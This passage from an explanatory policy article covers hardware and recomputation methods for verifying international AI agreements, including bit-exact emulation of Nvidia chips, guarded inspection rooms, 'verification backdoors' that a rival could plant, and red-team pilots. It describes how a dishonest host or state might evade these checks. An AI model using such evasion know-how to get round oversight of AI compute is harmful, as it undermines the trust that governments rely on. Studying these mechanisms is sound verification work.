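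Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For a site with 100,000 chips, they estimate that the hard drives to store a year of the host's records would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

### Rerunning the work exactly

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the answer. If a computer keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips do many additions at once, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. Most plans for recomputation therefore require only an approximate match, which leaves a dishonest host some room to hide things.

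*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that chips of the same type can give identical results with ordinary, unmodified software if a few conditions stay the same. These include the software version, the number format and the batch size, which is how many requests the chip handles together. A100 chips rented from two different cloud companies agreed to the last bit. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models, in which the order of the additions depended on tiny differences in timing.

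Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the chips' arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced results from Nvidia's L40, L40S, A100 and H100 chips. Chinese inspectors could therefore use Chinese processors to check work done in Virginia, without having to trust Nvidia's chips or buy them, which export controls restrict. The host could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding differences.

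Emulation is slow. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip and would be practical only on a very small scale. A random sample may be small enough. If each of 3,200 sampled answers had taken half a second of one chip's time, emulating them all would cost as much as

3,200 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 16 million seconds

or about 4,400 hours, of chip time. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that comes to roughly $13,000.

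The method is not yet ready for inspectors to use on leading AI systems. Cankaya tested repeat runs on real chips with models from several families, including Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. But the emulator has reproduced only one complete model, Qwen 3 4B, which is tiny by current standards. The work covers running models but not training them, and only on Nvidia's chips. To check the data centre in Guizhou, somebody would need to write an emulator for Huawei's chips, and China would have to let the Americans test it against real ones.

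### Where to rerun it

The inspector's computers must run the host's model to repeat its work, so the host has to be sure that the inspectors cannot take the model with them. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the responsibility so that each side relies mainly on its own precautions. The inspector would supply, guard and operate the computers. The host would control the room around them, block radio signals with metal shielding, search people on their way out and limit what information the computers can send out.

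*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called computing that both sides trust "a tall order" in 2024. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable, with simple monitoring hardware at each site and a "mutually verified data center" to analyse the evidence. They reached this view despite some pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training over many small sites and that militaries would insist on keeping their AI work secret.

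Harack and colleagues also consider a facility on neutral ground, which would make it harder for either government to shut the other out during a dispute. But American and Chinese companies would have to send their most valuable models abroad, to a building that intelligence agencies would want to get into. Being in a neutral country also doesn't guarantee that a facility is independent. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold rigged encryption machines to foreign governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. For routine checks, a guarded room beside each data centre seems better, because the models would stay in the country. A neutral site might still be worth having for the few cases in which the two sides got different results.

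### The risk of building it together

Joint work can expose chip secrets and also gives each side a chance to cheat. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a rival's engineers could plant "verification backdoors", which would let their country pretend to comply.

A shared guarantee processor is the most exposed to both dangers, because its designers would have to discuss how data moves in and out of the AI chip. The optical gateway is less exposed, since the two sides would agree only on the signals and rules, and each would build its own equipment. Even so, a rival could argue for a rule with a hidden weakness, for example by persuading the others that the warden could safely leave one part of the header alone.

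The paper proposes developing the technology in public and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This should help, though an intelligence agency that found a flaw might keep it secret and use it. The paper concludes that verification is one of the easier areas of AI safety for rivals to work on together, easier than shared infrastructure or tests of what models can do. That seems right for external devices, which reveal little about the chips they monitor, but it is more doubtful for anything inside the chip.

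### Pilots and lead times

Two companies are testing some of these ideas. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses a method called DiFR, which allows for small differences between the original result and the rerun.

Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed with H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the mechanisms, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo described both projects after the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, but reported no results and mentioned no Chinese participants. The pilots may show whether the devices work, but without Chinese engineers they will provide little evidence of whether China would trust them.

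Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. The ratings most relevant here are:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections of data centres, rough monitoring of power use |
| Near term | Location checks by software, chip registries, attestation with today's commercial chips |
| Needs research and development | Guarantee processors, proof of how a developer trained a model, attestation that could resist a hostile state |
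| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several parties have signed |

The guarantee processor therefore needs years of engineering, and giving several governments joint control over what it permits is even further off. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. If work started now, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also warns that chip factories may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the feature into every advanced chip.

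External equipment could be ready sooner because data centres would not have to replace their chips first. Ansari did not rate network taps or optical splitters. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. But the processor would still need a working prototype, which Ansari's rating implies did not exist by April 2026, and states would have to trust it. An agreement signed in the next year or two would have to rely mostly on inspectors and power meters.

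### What one country can usefully build alone

Some of the work does not have to wait for an agreement. A part built by one country is most useful to its rival if the rival's engineers can make their own copy and get the same results:

| Part | Value to the other side |
|---|---|
| Published specification for a tap or gateway | High, because its engineers can study the design and build their own |
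| Emulator with public source code | High, because they can run it on their own processors and compare it with real chips |
| Results of attacks on a prototype | High if they can repeat the tests, low if they have to take the results on trust |
| Method for timing a chip's replies | High, though they would want to run their own servers |
| Secret signing keys | Almost none, because the builder may have kept copies |
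| Closed chips and firmware | Low, because they cannot see what else is inside |

Cankaya has published the emulator's source code, so Chinese engineers could already test it without asking anyone's permission.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how American technology could develop into an international system. American export controls and commercial demand for security would fund the early versions. If governments later wanted an agreement, perhaps after a serious incident, the manufacturer would share its designs and source code. Experts from the other side would question each design decision and take sample devices apart. The parties would use the existing equipment while they developed a replacement together.

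This could save several years, but Chinese officials would probably distrust the early devices, as they did the H20. The route also depended on an American export framework from January 2025 that the Trump administration has since dropped. Public specifications and repeatable tests would be easier to transfer, because Chinese engineers could use them without accepting any of the original devices.

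In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* explains that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early links were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. American engineers could probably also explain a network tap to their Chinese counterparts without revealing secrets, but not the internal design of an H100 chip.
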